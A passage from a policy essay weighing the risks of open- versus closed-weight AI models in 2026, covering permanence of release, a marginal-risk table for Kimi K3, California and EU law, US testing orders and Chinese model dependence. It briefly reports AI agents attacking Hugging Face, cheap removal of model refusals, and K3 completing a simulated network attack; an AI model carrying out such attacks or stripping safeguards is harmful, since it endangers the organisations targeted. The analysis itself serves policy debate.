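The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that government restrictions are the greater danger at present because they would favour one kind of product over another, raise costs and weaken American companies against foreign ones. It accepts that concerns about computer security and about Chinese models in some infrastructure are valid, but wants policymakers to treat them as questions about AI in general. This is a reasonable case against favouring closed models by default, but it leaves out the one relevant difference between open and closed models, which is that a developer can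 withdraw only a closed one. Cato also gets its main example wrong by saying that Claude attacked Hugging Face, when the agents that did so were OpenAI's.

### Whether anything can be undone, and who gains

Everyone in the dispute accepts that a release is permanent. Sanfilippo replies that closed weights can leak too, and those of Meta's first LLaMA models did. But a company can make a leak less likely by improving its security, whereas publishing the weights is certain to make them available to everyone. A thief may also keep stolen weights private, which limits how many people can misuse them. Permanence is therefore a drawback of releasing weights. How much it matters depends on the worst thing the model could help someone do, and it hardly matters if the worst is spam.

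The claim that defenders gain as much as attackers is easiest to support for hacking. Sanfilippo argues that volunteers who maintain free software can't find all their bugs unless a company admits them to a special programme, while attackers can retrain an open model without anyone's permission. Hugging Face provided a real example of the benefit to defenders when it used GLM-5.2 after being attacked.

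Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting a population takes years even in the best case. Biology differs from hacking mainly in how fast a defence can spread. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, although many small organisations install it late or never, whereas a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and injected. The signatories' claim is therefore plausible for hacking, the only one of the two that the letter discusses, but weak for biology.

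Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions. Tests can show what a model would let an attacker do, but only experience after release can show how many defenders would use it and how quickly.

### Whether one developer's restraint matters

Another argument for releasing weights is that somebody else will do so anyway. Just Security applies it to countries, arguing that if American developers stopped releasing open-weight models, China probably wouldn't slow down and the rest of the world would build on Chinese models. Events in June 2026 gave this argument some support. Lawfare reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two strongest models, and the next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it.

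The argument works only for abilities that are already public or soon will be. If a developer is well ahead of all other open models, its release brings the danger sooner, and defenders lose months they could have used. In the summer of 2026 the leading open models followed one another within weeks, so one company's restraint would have delayed the danger only briefly. But each company can excuse its own release this way, and the combined risk still grows. The argument is therefore a better case for the futility of one developer's voluntary restraint than for the safety of release. Common rules would solve that problem if China joined them. Amodei says that testing has to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten China too.

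### Power and profit

The order of 12 June is also the best evidence for the claim that closed models concentrate power. It required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers. A business running downloaded weights on its own computers would have kept access to its model.

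Open weights reduce this dependence but do not end it. Few organisations can afford to run a model as large as K3, and users of any open model still rely on a handful of companies to publish the next one. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, thinks open weights could concentrate power in the long run. He argues that they discourage investment in new models, and that their dominance would lead to "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as a public service. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and it favours a mixture of open and closed models.

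Critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accuse Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei accepts that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, but says this was never his goal. The same suspicion applies to supporters of open weights such as Nvidia, which sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Both sides have money at stake, so their motives are a poor guide to who is right. It is more useful to ask whom a particular rule would burden. Mandatory testing with an exemption for less capable models would spare most small developers, but it would still favour large companies over a small one that built a very capable open model.

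People also reach different conclusions because they fear different things. Farahany, who writes a newsletter on law and technology, summarises one speaker's view that someone worried about bias will want open weights so that researchers can check for it, while someone worried about catastrophe will want closed weights. The speaker thinks the evidence supports neither side yet and advises against early restrictions.

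### The marginal-risk framework applied to Kimi K3

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step framework for making such arguments more precise in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted anyone who warns about open models to show how large the models' marginal risk is. The table applies the six steps to one danger, using the British and American government tests of K3.

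| Step | Applied to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | A criminal group with its own server uses K3 to break into small companies |
| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Such groups already use stolen passwords, bought tools and skilled hackers, and some misuse closed models |
| 3. Assess the existing defences | Software updates, monitoring and backups limit many attacks, but small companies often neglect them |
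| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | K3 completed one of ten attacks on a simulated network, and GLM-5.2 completed none. Nobody has compared criminals who have K3 with criminals who don't |
| 5. Judge how easily defenders can adapt | They can search for weaknesses with the same models, though small companies would need outside help |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | The simulation had no defenders, ten attempts are few, and real criminals may use the model better or worse than the testers did |

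The steps show only that K3 probably adds some risk for small companies, mostly from groups that can afford a server but lack skilled hackers, and nobody knows how much. The fourth step is the weak one, because the tests measured what K3 can do rather than how much risk it adds. Kapoor and colleagues found the same weakness in 2024 in existing research, which they concluded was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The laboratory trial with novices had the kind of comparison group they asked for, but it tested closed models.

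The conclusion also goes out of date quickly. If Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 are right, K3 lost its lead in hacking within weeks, and its marginal risk shrank although K3 had not changed. An assessment therefore needs to record its date and the models it compared. Even a precise estimate of marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because the framework doesn't set a limit on how much added risk is acceptable or weigh that risk against the benefits.

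### What California and the EU require

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to test a model before publishing its weights. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, considered restrictions on publishing weights in a July 2024 report that President Biden had ordered. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions then or to rule them out for the future. The report imposed no requirements on people who publish weights, but advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance and act if a model crossed them.

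California's legislature went further that summer with a bill known as SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan and barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass deaths or comparably severe harm. Developers would also have needed a way to shut down the copies they controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded.

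The harder part of SB 1047 for open-weight developers was responsibility for altered versions of their models. The original developer would have remained responsible unless someone else had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning the model. Removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer would have had to plan for versions without them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

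A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose safety information. It uses the same limit of 10²⁶ calculations and applies to open and closed models alike. Developers above the limit must publish a report with each new model they release and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their approach to assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. SB 53 doesn't require a model to pass any test, so a developer can publish dangerous weights without breaking this law as long as it follows its published approach and describes the risks honestly.

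The EU's AI Act partially exempts open-weight models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use. Nobel (2025) argues that policymakers should assess the openness of each component in this way, because opening one may serve a goal that opening another undermines. Developers who qualify don't have to prepare the technical documents that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a policy for respecting copyright and must publish a summary of their training data.

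The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The developer of such a model has to notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce any systemic risks it finds, and report serious incidents. These duties are the same for open and closed models. The Act doesn't forbid releasing the weights, but a developer would have trouble complying if it couldn't reduce a serious risk in a model that others can change.

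California's limit is ten times the EU's, and K3 probably falls between them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each word-piece. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would cross the EU's limit after about 16 trillion word-pieces and California's after about 160 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on roughly 36 trillion in 2025, and a similar amount would put K3 between the two limits. Later rounds of training also count and could raise K3's total.

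### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It sets up a voluntary programme in which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order says that nothing in this programme authorises compulsory licensing of new models, and it doesn't mention open weights.

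Officials presented the details to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It also reports that the framework says nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. A person who publishes weights in the United States therefore has no duty under this programme and is not expected to take part voluntarily.

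News reports differ on whether the exemption covers only American models. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) says it covers open models made by US companies, as does Xinhua's Chinese-language report *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). But The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would not face testing either. Two other reports mention no limit by country: *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*, by Reuters in The Business Times, and Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

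The exemption thus appears to cover open models from anywhere. The Journal's wording may reflect the programme's dependence on the cooperation of American companies, since Chinese developers have little reason to seek the US government's goodwill. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not released the text by mid-October, so outsiders cannot use it to confirm this. The exemption also may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies they were considering adding open models later.

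For now, the government looks most closely at models that developers can still withdraw. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary in name only, because the administration forced Anthropic's models off the market in June and, two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers of open models have faced no similar intervention.

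The practical argument for this arrangement is that open models trail closed ones, so testing the best closed models gives the government an idea of what open ones will be able to do some months later. But advance notice helps only if somebody acts on it, and the official test covers hacking and leaves out biology, where the permanence of a release matters most. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible approach, saying that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours.

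### Dependence on China and harmful output

Much of the American debate since August has been about Chinese models, and it mixes two concerns. One is that an open-weight model will help someone do harm, a risk that doesn't depend on where the model was made. The other is that American companies and agencies will come to rely on China for an important technology. A writer in Lawfare accepts that misuse is a real risk but doesn't think it is the largest issue Chinese open models raise.

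The House report of 20 November is mostly about dependence on Chinese models. Andrew Garbarino, who tried stripped models at the April demonstration, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, led a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Yeni Şafak reports that they made 12 recommendations. Their proposals, none of which is law, would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and create a way to record which models a product contains.

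The investigators examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all of which had used Chinese models. They did not establish that this had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data. The models may still have hidden weaknesses, but without such evidence the case for restrictions rests on harm that might happen. Demand for the Chinese models comes largely from their performing well enough and costing less than the closed American ones.

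Garbarino and Moolenaar also want the government to support more American open-weight models. That would reduce dependence on China but could add to the risk of harmful output, since a person can strip the safeguards from an American model as easily as from a Chinese one. Removing Chinese models from government offices would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

The administration is considering a milder measure that would require companies to post on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Officials hope this would discourage companies from using it without provoking industry or Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It is unclear whether the idea will become a formal rule. Disclosure could embarrass Airbnb, whose customer service runs on Alibaba's Qwen, but the requirement wouldn't affect anyone who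 uses a model in secret. A US government website had itself been using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

Other options would restrict the developers or the companies that host their models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration has considered making American hosts liable for security breaches caused by Chinese models and putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would cut off American access unless a company had a licence. By late November the administration had taken neither step, and a White House official said strong support for open-weight models was its "clear and long-standing policy".

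Export controls can't do much about weights that are already public. President Biden's final rule on AI exports, from January 2025, restricted the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration withdrew the rule a few months later. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if the government applies them at the right points. Chips are the obvious point, because developers need many of them to train a strong model and users need some to run it. Limiting chips could slow the next open model, but copies of K3 will keep working on hardware people already own.

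The clearest signs of limits in China are Z.ai's planned delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights and Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro's training data. Both developers acted voluntarily, and both steps were modest. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public inside the country and mainly concern the content those services produce. They were not designed to keep dangerous capabilities out of weights that people download abroad.

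Congress has not settled any of this. In August five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with them on a law to make testing of the most advanced American models permanent. The Center for American Progress describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with the most powerful models. It also wants courts to be able to review any order restricting a model, open or closed. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).
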